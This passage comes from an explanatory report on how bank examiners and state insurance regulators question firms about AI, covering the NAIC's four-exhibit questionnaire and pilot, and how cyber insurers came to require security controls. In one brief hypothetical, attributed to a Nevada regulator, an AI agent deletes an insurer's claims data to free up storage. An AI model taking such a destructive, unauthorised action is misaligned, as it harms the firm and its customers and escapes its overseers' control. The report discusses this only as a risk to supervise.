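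**Interviews and walk-throughs.** Staff explain their work, and examiners watch a process from beginning to end. An OCC official said in a speech that effective supervisors need qualities including curiosity, tolerance for tough conversations and "a nose for b.s." (OCC, 2024). With the payments agent, an examiner could ask the person responsible to demonstrate the kill switch, and ask who can use it at 2 a.m. on a Sunday and what happens to payments that are halfway through. If the bank relies on a human on the loop, the examiner can ask how many payments the agent makes in a minute, because a person watching 400 payments a minute has the authority to intervene but little practical ability to do so.

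Examiners sample individual loans or transactions and trace how the bank handled them. This works less well for a system that may give different answers to the same question, because running it again won't necessarily show what happened the first time. The examiner needs a stored record of what the system received and produced.

Rare errors are also difficult to find by sampling. Suppose a payments system makes one serious error in every 10,000 payments, at random. A sample of 100 payments has about a 1% chance of including an error. To have a 95% chance of finding one, the examiner would need to check about 30,000. It makes more sense to review complaints, staff overrides of the system and the largest payments, and then ask how the bank would detect other errors. The OCC suggests that banks monitor both average performance and the rare events that could cause material harm.

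At the exit meeting that ends an examination, examiners discuss their provisional conclusions with management, which can correct errors of fact. AI makes some of these facts harder to establish. If the bank says that the vendor fixed a problem last week, neither side may be able to confirm it during the meeting.

**Written findings.** The examiners then send the board a report, with ratings and any matters requiring attention. These documents are confidential, which makes it harder for the bank to share them with a vendor that must fix the problem. The FDIC and OCC proposed in 2026 to let banks disclose some supervisory information without prior approval, and took comments until 5 October, according to Morrison Foerster's *Monthly Deposits* (2026). The firm welcomed the proposals because the existing rules often cause friction between banks and their technology partners.

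**Follow-up.** After an MRA, the bank's management plans the correction and sets a deadline, and the board oversees the work. Examiners later check whether the correction has worked. If it hasn't, the agency can take enforcement action, such as ordering the bank to stop a practice. A correction to an AI system may not last, because the vendor's next update can bring back the original fault. Examiners have good reason to ask for test results from the version in use before closing the matter.

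### A higher bar for findings

The OCC and FDIC proposed a rule on matters requiring attention (MRAs) in October 2025, finalised it on 27 August 2026 and put it into effect on 2 November. The rule raised the bar for examiners to criticise a weakness at a bank. The OCC's AI framework followed two days after the rule took effect and gave examiners better questions to ask about AI.

The rule includes the first regulatory definition of an "unsafe or unsound practice", the usual ground for an enforcement action. Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026) explains that the practice must be contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation. It must also have materially harmed the bank's finances, or be likely to cause such harm or a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund.

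The standard for issuing MRAs is now stricter too. Examiners must put material financial risks ahead of weaknesses in policies, process and documentation, according to Cooley's *FDIC, OCC Redefine ‘Unsafe or Unsound Practices’ and Raise Bar for MRAs* (2026). They can still share lesser concerns as "supervisory observations" and raise breaches of law. The rule gives the bankers much of what the agencies refused them in 2021.

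The effect on AI findings will depend on how much money is at stake. Suppose nobody has tested the payments agent's kill switch. If the agent can draw on the bank's main accounts without a limit, an examiner can easily describe a material loss. If the bank caps the agent at $10,000 a day, it would lose about $2.5 million even if every payment went wrong for a year. At a bank with $5 billion in assets, that is probably too little for an MRA.

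When a bank's chatbot misstates fees, customers bear the loss. An examiner might therefore have more success showing that the bank broke a consumer protection law than arguing that the chatbot endangers the bank's finances.

Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement* reports that, under the rule, the OCC may take enforcement action against a large or complex bank over practices that it would tolerate at a community bank. The OCC also published its internal manual on MRAs for the first time, so banks can see how examiners are supposed to decide.

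The Fed did not join the OCC and FDIC rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026). A future Fed could reverse that guidance more easily than the OCC and FDIC could repeal their rule. Bankers had raised a similar concern about the 2018 statement on guidance.

### The case for the change and the case against it

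The OCC and FDIC (2026) explained the rule as a way to focus examiners on material financial risks ahead of concerns about policies, process and documentation. According to the law firm Winthrop & Weinstine (2026), the rule responded to several years of complaints from banks about inconsistent findings, a growing number of MRAs and expectations with little connection to financial risk. The history of SR 11-7 lends the complaints some support, because community banks were paying for annual validations that the OCC said it had never required. Examiners could easily put paperwork ahead of risk with AI too, because an examiner who does not understand a language model can still ask for more policies about it.

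The main objection is that weaknesses in process often appear before losses do. An untested kill switch causes no loss until the bank needs it. The Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has called for scrapping the new limits for roughly this reason. The OCC made a similar case in its 2024 speech. The official said banks had come through that year's CrowdStrike disruption, when a faulty security update crashed computers around the world, partly because examiners had pressed them for years to fix outdated and neglected systems. An agency's praise of its own work is weak evidence, but the example shows that early criticism is meant to get weaknesses fixed before they cause losses.

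Examiners may also carry on much as before. The American Action Forum (2026), a think tank that describes the rule as a check on overreach, thinks the shift could remain "largely theoretical" unless the culture among supervisors changes. Silvia, a lawyer at Duane Morris, told Banking Dive that it would be surprising if long-serving examiners suddenly changed their perspective. Silvia was discussing OCC changes that give examiners more discretion, and added that this could also make examinations less consistent. If examiners do resist, a bank might hear the same criticism of its AI as before, now labelled an observation. Some banks would presumably still act on it, since the same examiner may be back next year.

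### The bank's rating

Examiners also rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 under the CAMELS system, which the agencies developed in 1979. They rate its capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, and then give it an overall rating. More than 8,500 institutions receive these confidential ratings, according to Morgan Lewis' *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (2026). Weak control of AI would usually worsen the management rating, though an AI lending model that approved bad loans would also worsen the asset quality rating.

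On 19 May 2026 the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), through which the agencies set common examination standards, proposed the first major revision of the bank rating system since 1996. Examiners now give management special consideration when they decide a bank's overall rating. Orrick's *FFIEC proposes revisions to interagency bank rating system* (2026) reports that the proposal would remove this extra weight and tie the management rating to a threshold of material financial risk. The rating system would keep its six components. A profitable, well-capitalised bank that couldn't say which AI systems it was running would then be at less risk of a poor rating.

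The argument over CAMELS resembles the one over MRAs. Supporters want ratings to depend on what examiners can measure. Alix (2026), in *Examiners Will Dial Back on Management in Ratings Revamp*, expects much of the industry to welcome the proposal, but reports a worry that banks would become less able to respond to surprises such as an IT failure or the sudden departure of a chief executive. Examiners can learn little about either from capital and earnings until it happens. Comments on the proposal closed on 17 August 2026 (FFIEC, 2026). Unlike the rule on MRAs, the proposal has not taken effect, so the 1996 criteria still apply.

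## Examining an insurer's use of AI

In the United States, state insurance departments, rather than the federal government, examine insurers. They carry out two main kinds of examination. In a financial examination, they check whether an insurer can pay its claims. In a market conduct examination, they check how it treats customers when it sells policies, sets prices and handles claims. A pricing model can be a problem in either, because prices that are too low threaten the insurer's solvency and unfair prices harm its customers.

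State insurance regulators use the same form to count generative AI and ordinary pricing formulas, whereas the federal banking agencies left generative AI out of their 2026 guidance on model risk.

### The bulletin of December 2023

In December 2023 the NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators, adopted a model bulletin on AI that sets out what regulators expect of insurers. Each state can issue the bulletin as guidance under its own authority. *Regulators adopt AI bulletin for insurers after final debate over 'bias'* (Hilton, 2023) describes "last-minute wrangling" before the adoption.

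According to the NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence*, regulators use the bulletin to remind insurers that existing insurance law covers decisions they make with AI. That law already forbids arbitrary, capricious or unfairly discriminatory decisions. *The National Association of Insurance Commissioners has Entered the AI Chat*, a law firm's article on JD Supra, explains that the standard is the same whatever tools the insurer uses. An insurer is therefore still responsible for wrongly denying a claim, even if the error came from a vendor's model.

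Regulators also expect each insurer to have an AI systems (AIS) program, meaning controls and processes for using AI responsibly. The program can include general guidelines, risk management, internal controls and oversight of vendors. Regulators describe the information they may request in an examination, so insurers could start assembling their answers two years before the NAIC's pilot began.

By early 2026, 23 states and Washington, D.C., had adopted the bulletin, according to *NAIC AI Systems Tool Enters 12-State Pilot in 2026* (Mills, 2026). The count is a news site's, not the NAIC's. More than half the states had not adopted the bulletin, but an insurer that sells nationally may follow it everywhere anyway, since one AIS program is simpler to run than a different arrangement in each state.

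The bulletin doesn't seem to have been enough by itself. Fenwick's *Tracking The Evolution Of AI Insurance Regulation In 2025* reports that 92% of the health insurers in NAIC surveys were using AI or planned to, as were 88% of car insurers, 70% of home insurers and 58% of life insurers. Nearly a third of the health insurers did not regularly test their models for bias or discrimination, although regulators recommend this in the bulletin. These insurers were reporting to regulators and had reason to look diligent, so the true share may be higher.

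Colorado has gone beyond guidance. Since November 2023, it has required life insurers that use outside consumer data to set up a governance and risk management framework, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Regulators split as NAIC group weighs AI rules for insurers*. Doug Ommen, Iowa's insurance commissioner, told other regulators that further legal action might be needed but could be premature. He wanted them to first use the bulletin and a new set of questions to learn what companies were doing.

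### The four exhibits

That set of questions is the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, which regulators first called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool. Version 5.0, from the end of August 2026, appears in NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), along with minutes and industry comments. The supplement consists of four questionnaires, called exhibits.

In Exhibit A, the insurer fills in a table with thirteen rows, one for each area of its business, from marketing to reinsurance. For each area it counts the AI systems in use and those it has added recently. It also counts the models with a direct consumer impact and those with a material financial impact, and sorts both groups into generalised linear models (GLMs), which are statistical formulas that insurers often use for pricing, generative or agentic models, and all other models. A system here is the whole arrangement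 that produces an output, and a model is a component that learned from data, so one claims system might contain three models.

A model has direct consumer impact if it makes a decision, or suggests one to a person, that could determine a consumer's premium, eligibility or claim outcome. Whether a model has material financial impact depends on a dollar threshold. The regulator can set the threshold or let the insurer use its own and explain it.

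In the second part of Exhibit A, the regulator requests documents showing how the insurer calculated its threshold and how it assesses AI risk. The regulator also requests an inventory that gives each model's use, impact and inherent risk, which is the risk before controls are taken into account. Suppose an insurer's model denies claims and a person checks every denial. If the insurer allowed for that check when it rated the model, it might rate the model low-risk, and the regulator might never ask whether the person really checks.

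In Exhibit B, which covers the AIS program, the insurer either completes a checklist with document names and page numbers or writes a narrative. For models with direct consumer impact, the narrative must cover whether a person is in the loop, whether the system handles a high volume of transactions, how the insurer finds and fixes errors, and whether it cut staff when it introduced the system. The staffing question is useful because an insurer that has dismissed most of its claims reviewers will struggle to show that people still review claims properly.

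Human review doesn't guarantee better decisions, though. At an August meeting in NAIC's *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee* (2026), Florida Commissioner Yaworsky described a scenario in which a health insurer's almost fully automated claims process was more accurate than its usual one. Most people who discussed it with Yaworsky still wanted substantial human involvement, even if the results were worse.

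In Exhibit C, the insurer answers fifteen questions about each high-risk model. They cover the version number, who built the model, whether the insurer can modify it, its limits, the date of its last test and any action regulators have taken over it. A test date from two years ago would worry an examiner if the vendor updates the model every few months.

Exhibit D lists 24 types of data, including aerial imagery, education level, medical information, social media and voice analysis, and has a row where the regulator can add others. For each type that a model uses, the insurer must explain how the model uses it, state whether it comes from the insurer's own records or from a vendor, and name any vendor. Even if an insurer's models don't use race, an examiner who sees that they use ZIP codes and household income can ask whether those data act as a proxy for race.

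Regulators can send Exhibit A first and use the answers to decide whether to send the rest. They may stop there if the insurer uses little AI or uses it only where the inherent risk is low. An examiner reviewing only claims might also stop if the insurer uses AI only in marketing.

### An insurer with 40 models

Suppose a home and car insurer has 40 models in its inventory. In Exhibit A, it reports 12 with direct consumer impact and 3 with material financial impact.

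| Business area | Consumer impact: GLMs | Consumer impact: generative or agentic | Consumer impact: other | Financial impact: all types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratemaking | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Underwriting | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Claims | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Reserves | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Investment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

In a market conduct examination of claims, the regulator would concentrate on the four claims models and probably start with the generative one, which might read repair estimates and suggest a settlement to the adjuster who decides the claim. The regulator could learn from the narrative in Exhibit B how many suggestions each adjuster handles in a day and how often adjusters change them. Exhibit C would show when the insurer last tested the model, and Exhibit D would show whether the model uses data about the claimant as well as the car.

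In a financial examination, the regulator would begin with the last column. The insurer uses the reserves model to help decide how much money to set aside for future claims, so the regulator would want to know how the model affects the financial statements and who tested it.

The counts leave a lot out. The pricing model in the last column is probably also one of the five GLMs in its row, but the table doesn't show this. The two impact groups therefore cover either 14 or 15 different models, and the other 25 or 26 appear in neither. One of those might summarise medical records for adjusters. The NAIC classes a tool that provides information without suggesting a decision as "support", which falls outside its definition of direct consumer impact. An adjuster who reads only the summary will still decide the claim based on what the model included.

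A count also gives a model that handles 50 claims a year the same weight as one that handles 200,000. If the second model underpays each claim by $40, customers lose $8 million a year. The insurer gains the same amount, so the error may never show up as a financial problem. If the model instead overpays each claim by $40 and the insurer's threshold is $10 million, the insurer's loss is also below the threshold.

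Some dangerous systems have little effect on consumers or the accounts until they fail. At the working group's August meeting, Gennady Stolyarov, a Nevada regulator, compared a chatbot that misinforms a customer with an AI agent that deletes the insurer's claims data to free up storage. Staff can correct the chatbot's mistake, but the insurer might not recover from losing the data. An insurer that considered the agent a back-office tool could leave it out of both groups. The regulator would then have to find it in the inventory, if the insurer had listed it there.

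### The insurer decides what is high risk

Exhibit C covers only high-risk models, and the criteria for high risk are "set by the insurance company". In a 2025 draft, regulators had already asked about "high-risk AI systems, as defined by the company", according to Mayer Brown's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group*.

Regulators have good reasons to let insurers rate the risk of their own AI models. An insurer knows its models better than a regulator who has just received a list of them. A life insurer and a crop insurer face different dangers, and a fixed list of high-risk uses would soon be out of date. Insurers already rate their other risks, so the regulator can examine AI through an existing process. The examiner can also learn from an insurer's criteria what it has overlooked. An insurer that rates models only by how much money it could lose, for example, hasn't thought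 much about its customers.

An insurer that rates a model as high risk gets fifteen more questions about it, so it has a reason to rate the model lower. Even honest insurers will disagree about ratings. One might rate a claims model as high risk because it can deny a claim, while another rates the same vendor's model as moderate because a person signs off on each denial. If a regulator compared the two, the more cautious insurer would look riskier. The insurers that most need questioning may be those with too little experience of AI to recognise a dangerous use.

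The NAIC's definitions can be read leniently. Regulators give models that could cause "Adverse Consumer Outcomes" as an example of high risk, but they define such an outcome as one that harms a consumer in a way that violates insurance standards. An insurer that is confident its pricing model is legal could decide that the model can't cause one, even if it raises premiums for thousands of people. Material consumer impact is another example of high risk, so the model should still qualify, but the insurer decides what is material.

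Version 5.0 gives regulators some ways to check an insurer's risk ratings. For each model in the areas the regulator names, the inventory should list the insurer's inherent risk rating and the model's impact on consumers. If an insurer has rated a model that denies claims as "low", the examiner can see this and ask why. The examiner can also read the insurer's explanation of its risk assessment and choose which models the insurer must describe in Exhibit C.

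In the example, the insurer might rate only 3 of its 12 consumer models as high risk. A sensible regulator would ask for Exhibit C on those 3 and on a few of the other 9. If the answers for the lower-rated models were just as worrying, the regulator would have reason to distrust the ratings and ask about the rest. This takes time and some knowledge of AI, and a department short of either may accept the insurer's ratings.

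### The pilot

Twelve states began trying out the questions in March 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. They mostly approached insurers based in their own state, and their regulators talked every week, according to Bressler's *Technological Advancements Are Top of Mind at the NAIC* (2026). The plan was to finish in September, but PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* reported that the NAIC had warned some states might take longer.

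States used the questions in market conduct examinations, financial examinations, financial analyses and general inquiries, according to NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026). Some states added them to examinations they had already planned, while others sent them as a separate questionnaire. Each state could change the questions or add its own. This variation let regulators see how the supplement worked in different settings, but it makes the results hard to compare. An insurer may have answered more fully in a formal examination than in an inquiry, regardless of how the questions were worded.

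Ommen told the August meeting that regulators were receiving different kinds of responses. The NAIC also surveyed the companies about their experience. The survey can show which questions were unclear, but companies are unlikely to admit in it that they gave a misleading answer.

In a July letter to regulators, the American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI), a trade group, drew on its members' experiences to report that the term "Material Financial Impact" had caused significant confusion. The form also mentioned an "AI System Model" without defining it, so companies couldn't tell whether to count systems or models, and two insurers with identical technology could have reported very different numbers.

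### The autumn revision

The NAIC fixed several of these problems in version 5.0. It defined an AI model, stated where companies should count systems and where they should count models, and tied materiality to the definition financial examiners already use. It also added questions on explainability and vendor oversight to Exhibit B and made its implied request for an inventory explicit.

The ACLI got some of the changes it wanted. The new table omits AI used in legal and compliance work and in services for insurance agents, which the group had objected to counting, and its description of the "Other" row is almost word for word the one the group proposed. But the ACLI had also asked for "Consumer Impact" to cover only systems that face consumers or inform decisions that directly and adversely affect them. The NAIC's new definition of direct consumer impact does not require an adverse effect.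 This seems right, since a model that speeds up payment for some claimants may leave others waiting, and an insurer that looked only at refusals would miss that difference in treatment.

The longest dispute has been over GLMs. An early draft of the questions excluded them, and by December 2025 industry representatives were questioning their inclusion, according to minutes from the NAIC (2025). A GLM for car insurance might multiply a base premium of $800 by 1.5 for a driver under 25 and by 1.2 for a certain ZIP code, giving $1,440, so the effect of each factor is easy to see. The ACLI argued that regulators already understand such models, often examine them when reviewing an insurer's rates, and would gain little from more reports on them.

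The NAIC kept GLMs in, on the grounds that they can also cause unfair discrimination. In the example, the 1.2 for a ZIP code is easy to see, but that doesn't show whether it is fair. The ACLI cited the EU's insurance supervisor, which had concluded that the risks of GLMs come mainly from governance and business practices rather than the type of model. That is a good reason not to treat GLMs as a special technical danger, but because the questionnaire is largely about governance, it is a poor reason to leave them out.

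As a compromise, the regulators gave GLMs their own columns in Exhibit A, so that an examiner can see at once if an insurer uses only GLMs and decide whether to continue. Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* described the September changes as broadening the pilot's scope.

Regulators planned to take comments on version 5.0 for 30 days, revise it, take comments on version 6.0 for 14 days, and consider adopting version 7.0 at the Fall National Meeting, according to papers from the NAIC (2026). The NAIC's *2026 Charges* lists public discussions of the supplement on 8 October and 2 November and a working group session at the Fall National Meeting on 16 November. It is unclear whether the NAIC adopted the supplement there. Adoption would not oblige any state to use it, and states had been sending out the questions since March without adoption.

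### The industry's objections

Hilton reports in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that trade groups were heavily criticising the project before the pilot began. One fair criticism is that regulators can choose whether to use the questions, while companies have to answer them.

*NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams* (Hilton, 2025) reported that Ommen described the questions as an option that would help regulators understand what companies were doing. The criticism applies partly to examinations in general, because any examination is compulsory for the company and largely discretionary for the regulator. It is stronger here because insurers had to answer questions that regulators considered unfinished.

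In February 2026 Commissioner Houdek of Wisconsin, who chairs the working group, said the scope was broad so that regulators could collect as much information as possible and narrow the questions later. Companies could comment before any vote. The minutes (NAIC, 2026) also record new wording clarifying that the governance questions do not create new requirements.

That wording protects an insurer that lacks a particular document, but not one whose answers reveal a breach of existing law. The NAIC's plan for the pilot (2026) leaves states free to take other regulatory action on AI. It would be strange to make a regulator ignore evidence that a model was unlawfully denying claims. But the threat of penalties gives companies a reason to answer narrowly, which makes a pilot less informative. In Mondaq's *What to Do if You Receive a NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*, lawyers advise insurers to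 treat a request both as a chance to shape the rules and as, in practice, an early examination, since the answers may affect what regulators examine next.

The American Property Casualty Insurance Association, which represents home, car and business insurers, also worried about repeated requests from different states, and the ACLI wanted companies to be able to give several states the same answers. Under version 5.0, an insurer can point to answers it has already given to any state, and the regulator "may accept" them if they are still current. A state that has rewritten the questions will probably want new answers.

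Exhibit D drew the strongest objection. The ACLI wanted to abolish it because companies have to gather the information by hand, the questions are too broad, and other NAIC groups are already working on vendors' data. One of those groups has drafted a framework for regulating the vendors whose data and models insurers use to price and underwrite home, car and business cover. If Exhibit D stayed, the ACLI wanted it limited to high-risk systems.

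The regulators kept Exhibit D and didn't limit it to high-risk systems. They removed a column that made companies name the relevant models again for every type of data, and told examiners they could drop types that don't suit the line of business. A life insurer, for example, need not explain that it has no data on vehicles. The exhibit does burden insurers, but if it covered only high-risk systems, an insurer could also avoid disclosing the data a model uses by rating the model as moderate risk. A better compromise might be to limit the exhibit to models with direct consumer impact, a category the NAIC itself defines. In the invented example, it would then cover 12 models instead of 40.

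### California's request

California took part in the pilot and has also started a separate inquiry. In November 2026 its insurance department announced a Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Survey, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026). The department wants to know how insurers use and govern AI, what part vendors play and how AI has affected insurers' operations. It will use the answers to decide whether consumers need more safeguards and whether insurers need new guidance or transparency standards.

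The state ran an earlier survey of this kind in 2024, when the department asked more than 50 property and casualty insurers about automated decision tools in pricing, underwriting, claims and other work. A law firm's article on JD Supra noted that individual answers were confidential but that the department might publish combined results, which could eventually help to justify a regulation.

California's new solvency rules will require insurers to assess how AI, climate risks and cyber threats could affect their finances, according to Insurance Journal's *California Finalizes Long-Term Solvency Requirements for Insurers* (2026).

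The department will hold a public online workshop on 15 December for insurers, consumer advocates, researchers and technology developers. Its topics include fairness, human oversight and insurers' responsibility for their vendors' technology. Survey answers are due on 30 December, so insurers can hear what consumer advocates and other participants want before they reply.

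## How cyber insurers came to require security controls

Insurers also question their own customers, and cyber insurers have done so since the late 1990s. Cyber insurance covers losses from attacks on computers and data, such as the cost of restoring files, income lost while systems are down, and claims from people whose records leaked. It is probably the best precedent for insurers' questions about AI. Insurers knew little about the risk when they began selling cyber insurance, and for years they asked about security without requiring much. They became stricter after heavy losses from ransomware, in which criminals lock a firm's files and demand payment.

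### The early forms

*The Evolution of Cyberinsurance* (Majuca, Yurcik and Kesan) traces the first policies against hackers to 1998. Technology companies offered them together with insurers, partly as a guarantee for their own services. The International Computer Security Association paid at most $20,000 per incident and $250,000 a year. The insurer Cigna, working with Cisco and the security firm NetSolve, offered up to $10 million, but customers had to buy a security assessment and monitoring.

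By the early 2000s insurers were selling broader policies, and some application forms had about 250 questions on topics such as the technology budget, virus protection and outsourcing. Applicants also attached their security policy, intrusion test results, senior officers' résumés and audited accounts. The insurer then reviewed the firm's premises, hiring procedures and network, scanned the network for weaknesses, and wrote a report recommending fixes.

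Insurers had two reasons to inspect applicants' security. Firms that know their security is poor have the most to gain from insurance, so an insurer that can't tell good applicants from bad ones may end up with the bad ones (adverse selection). A firm may also take less care once it has cover (moral hazard). An insurer can reduce both problems by inspecting applicants, sorting them into risk classes and giving discounts for good security. Majuca and colleagues thought this approach was working, but they relied partly on insurers' own forms and websites, so they may have described the process as more thorough than it usually was.

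### Shorter forms for smaller customers

An insurer can't afford to inspect every small firm that pays a few thousand dollars a year in premiums. As more small firms became potential customers, insurers often had to rely on questionnaires instead.

*The Data that Drives Cyber Insurance* (Nurse, Axon et al., 2020) reports on a focus group with 12 insurance professionals in Britain, including underwriters and claims specialists. Participants said insurers met large applicants' security chiefs and read detailed reports, but might see only the application form from a small one. Small firms disliked scrutiny and could easily go to a competitor. A claims specialist said that too many questions burden the applicant, but if the insurer asks too few, "it comes back to bite you." Insurers often accepted an applicant unless the risk was clearly unacceptable, and added protective terms.

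The participants also complained about badly worded questions. For example, a firm that tests its defences every month might have to answer "no" to a yes-or-no question about whether it tests them quarterly.

### Two studies of what insurers asked

Adriko and Nurse (2024), in *Does Cyber Insurance Promote Cyber Security Best Practice?*, credit Woods and co-authors (2017) with the first critical analysis of these forms. Woods's team collected 24 forms from British and American insurers and brokers, dating from 2008 to 2016. They compared the questions with two lists of good security practice and counted how many forms covered each item.

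Of the 24 forms, 23 had a question about protection from malicious software, 22 about legal compliance, 19 about backups and 18 about encryption. None had a question about keeping an inventory of authorised devices or software, although one of the two lists ranks those as its top two controls. Bank examiners and insurance regulators now ask about the AI inventory among their first questions.

Woods and co-authors suggested that insurers were acting in their own interest. A cyber policy usually lasts a year, so an insurer prefers controls that work immediately. It also has little reason to ask about losses it doesn't cover, and policies often excluded damage to reputation and stolen trade secrets. But Woods and co-authors could study only public forms, and an insurer might have asked about inventories in an interview.

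Romanosky and co-authors studied insurers' prices as well as their questions. They used documents that insurers had filed with state regulators between 2007 and 2017, and kept reading until new ones added no new themes. *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, a set of slides by Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, covers 69 documents on coverage and exclusions, 44 questionnaires and 96 rate schedules. Their 2019 paper covers 34 questionnaires, according to Adriko and Nurse.

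The questions covered the organisation, its technology, its policies and procedures, and its legal compliance. Insurers asked a lot about policies and data handling but very little about access control (who can log in to what), which became one of their main demands within a few years.

Romanosky and colleagues found three ways of setting a price. In the first, an insurer charged some small businesses a flat rate, regardless of their security. It multiplied the yearly chance of a computer attack (0.20%) by the average cost ($49,800) to get $99.60, then added a profit load to reach $153. In the second, the insurer started with a base rate for the firm's size and adjusted it for the industry and the amount of cover, so a hospital would pay more than an accounting firm.

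Only the third method based the price on answers about security. One California insurer asked whether the applicant had an information security policy and whether it reviewed that policy at least once a year. The insurer multiplied the premium by 0.80 to 0.90 if both answers were yes, and by 1.10 to 1.20 if both were no. On a $5,000 premium, the answers could therefore change the price by up to $2,000. This is an early example of how a questionnaire can reward paperwork compliance, since a firm could get the discount by having a policy document and reviewing it each year.

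Insurers admitted in their filings that they had little data. Some took figures from other kinds of insurance, and one based its rates on those of its main competitors, which the researchers described as using someone else's guess. The researchers considered the security questions reasonable but found little evidence that insurers had advanced methods for assessing the answers.

### Ransomware and the stricter forms

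Ransomware gangs can extort any firm that can't work without its computers, even one with no customer records worth stealing. These attacks exposed firms that insurers' forms were poorly suited to assess. An underwriter in the 2020 focus group complained that the standard forms concentrated on privacy and business interruption, and privacy questions are of little use for judging a manufacturer's risk.

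Attacks became more frequent and more severe, and cyber insurance prices rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, according to S&P Global (2025). Demand also grew. The share of the broker Marsh McLennan's clients with cyber cover rose from 26% in 2016 to 47% in 2020, according to a government report cited in *Fending Off the Lions* (Westby, 2021). The insurance industry calls such a period a hard market, in which cover is expensive, insurers are selective, and an applicant that one insurer turns down may struggle to find another.

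Insurers used this power to press for a few controls that could interrupt an attack. A typical gang logs in with a stolen password, spreads through the network and locks the files. Multi-factor authentication (MFA), a second proof of identity at login, makes the stolen password much less useful. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software watches laptops and servers for suspicious activity and may catch the gang as it spreads. A firm with offline backups can restore its files without paying.

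Some insurers refused applicants who lacked these controls. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026), a report for an association of insurance companies, describes an airport that Allianz declined to cover. It had no MFA for remote access, weak backup management and limited control over its vendors. Allianz also declined a financial firm with inadequate endpoint and network protection.

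Other insurers added a supplement on ransomware to their main application. At-Bay's *Ransomware Supplemental Application* (2024) has 21 numbered questions, including whether the applicant enforces MFA on all email and all remote access, how soon it installs critical security updates, and whether its endpoint tool covers all domain controllers (the servers that manage logins across the network). The applicant also chooses its endpoint product from a list of 22. The product's name is more useful than a "yes", presumably because At-Bay can compare the claims of customers who use different products.

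Chubb asks for more detail in its 17-page proposal form, *Cyber Enterprise Risk Management* (2022). An applicant must say what percentage of its employees, contractors, vendors and privileged users its remote access protections cover, and how many emergency accounts don't need multi-factor authentication (MFA). Chubb defines MFA in a glossary and rejects several weak substitutes, such as logging in through a private network connection or confirming one's identity once a month, so a firm that relies only on those can't truthfully say it uses MFA.

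Some of Chubb's questions are also harder to satisfy with a policy document. Chubb asks for the firm's target times for installing security updates and how well the firm met them over the past 12 months. It also asks whether the firm keeps an inventory of hardware and software and what percentage of its assets the inventory includes. Woods and co-authors had found no such question on any of the 24 forms they studied.

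Adriko and Nurse repeated the earlier study with 68 newer forms from 2016 to 2023, so their sample includes the ransomware years. They compared the forms with an international security standard, a US framework and a British scheme of basic controls. The forms covered these reasonably well overall but were weak on governance, incident response and recovery. Insurers had become stricter about particular controls without adopting the standards as a whole.

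### From an answer to the terms of cover

Suppose a ransomware attack would cost a firm $1 million. The yearly chance of an attack is 2% if the firm uses multi-factor authentication (MFA) and 5% if it doesn't. The expected yearly loss is the chance multiplied by the cost, or $20,000 with MFA and $50,000 without.

If the firm answers that it has no MFA, the insurer can decline the application, raise the premium, exclude ransomware, or refuse to start cover until the firm installs MFA. It can also set a larger deductible, which is the part of each loss that the firm pays itself, or a sublimit, which is a lower cap on what the policy pays for one kind of loss.

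| Insurer's response | Insurer's expected payout | Loss the firm can expect to bear |
|---|---|---|
| Decline | $0 | $50,000 |
| Higher premium | $50,000 | $0 |
| $250,000 deductible | $37,500 | $12,500 |
| $250,000 ransomware sublimit | $12,500 | $37,500 |
| Ransomware exclusion | $0 | $50,000 |
| MFA required before cover starts | $20,000 | $0 |

The two columns add up to $50,000 in every row except required MFA, where they add up to $20,000. The other responses only divide the loss differently, unless they persuade the firm to install MFA. A sublimit can protect the insurer while leaving the firm just as easy to attack. In this example, the insurer expects to pay less to a firm with a sublimit and no MFA than to a firm with MFA and full cover.

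An insurer can persuade the firm to adopt MFA by charging a high enough premium without it. If the insurer adds $10,000 for expenses and profit, it charges $30,000 with MFA and $60,000 without. If MFA costs the firm $20,000 a year, buying it lowers the firm's total cost from $60,000 to $50,000.

Real insurers seem to rely less on price than this. Pain and Romanosky include Dingchen Ning's summary of a study that used data from one of the largest US insurance brokers. In the screening data, which cover 2021 and 2022, firms' own answers about their security helped predict which of them got cover, but security scores from outside companies did not. Those scores also had little effect on premiums. Insurers mostly limited their exposure by capping the amount of cover, especially for large firms. The data come from one broker's clients in a hard market, so insurers may behave differently at other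 times.

Pain and Romanosky point out that a discount can be too small to matter. A firm won't spend $100,000 on security to save $10,000 on a policy that pays at most $100,000.

A required fix gets around this problem, and insurers sometimes work with customers on one. In a case supplied by the insurer Resilience, a veterinary medicine company could get only limited cover because its controls were immature. The insurer gave it a list of priorities, and the company put the critical controls in place. A survey by the security firm Delinea, which sells security products, found that about 96% of companies had bought at least one such product before an insurer approved them, though buying a product does not mean a company uses it well. The evidence on whether these controls reduced losses is mixed.

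### Why a soft market weakens the demand

In a soft market, insurers compete for customers and prices fall. Suppose a rival offers the firm in the example a policy for $35,000 and doesn't ask about MFA. The firm can pay $35,000 for that policy without MFA, or a total of $50,000 for MFA and the first insurer's policy. It will probably take the cheaper offer, and the first insurer will lose a customer because it asked about MFA.

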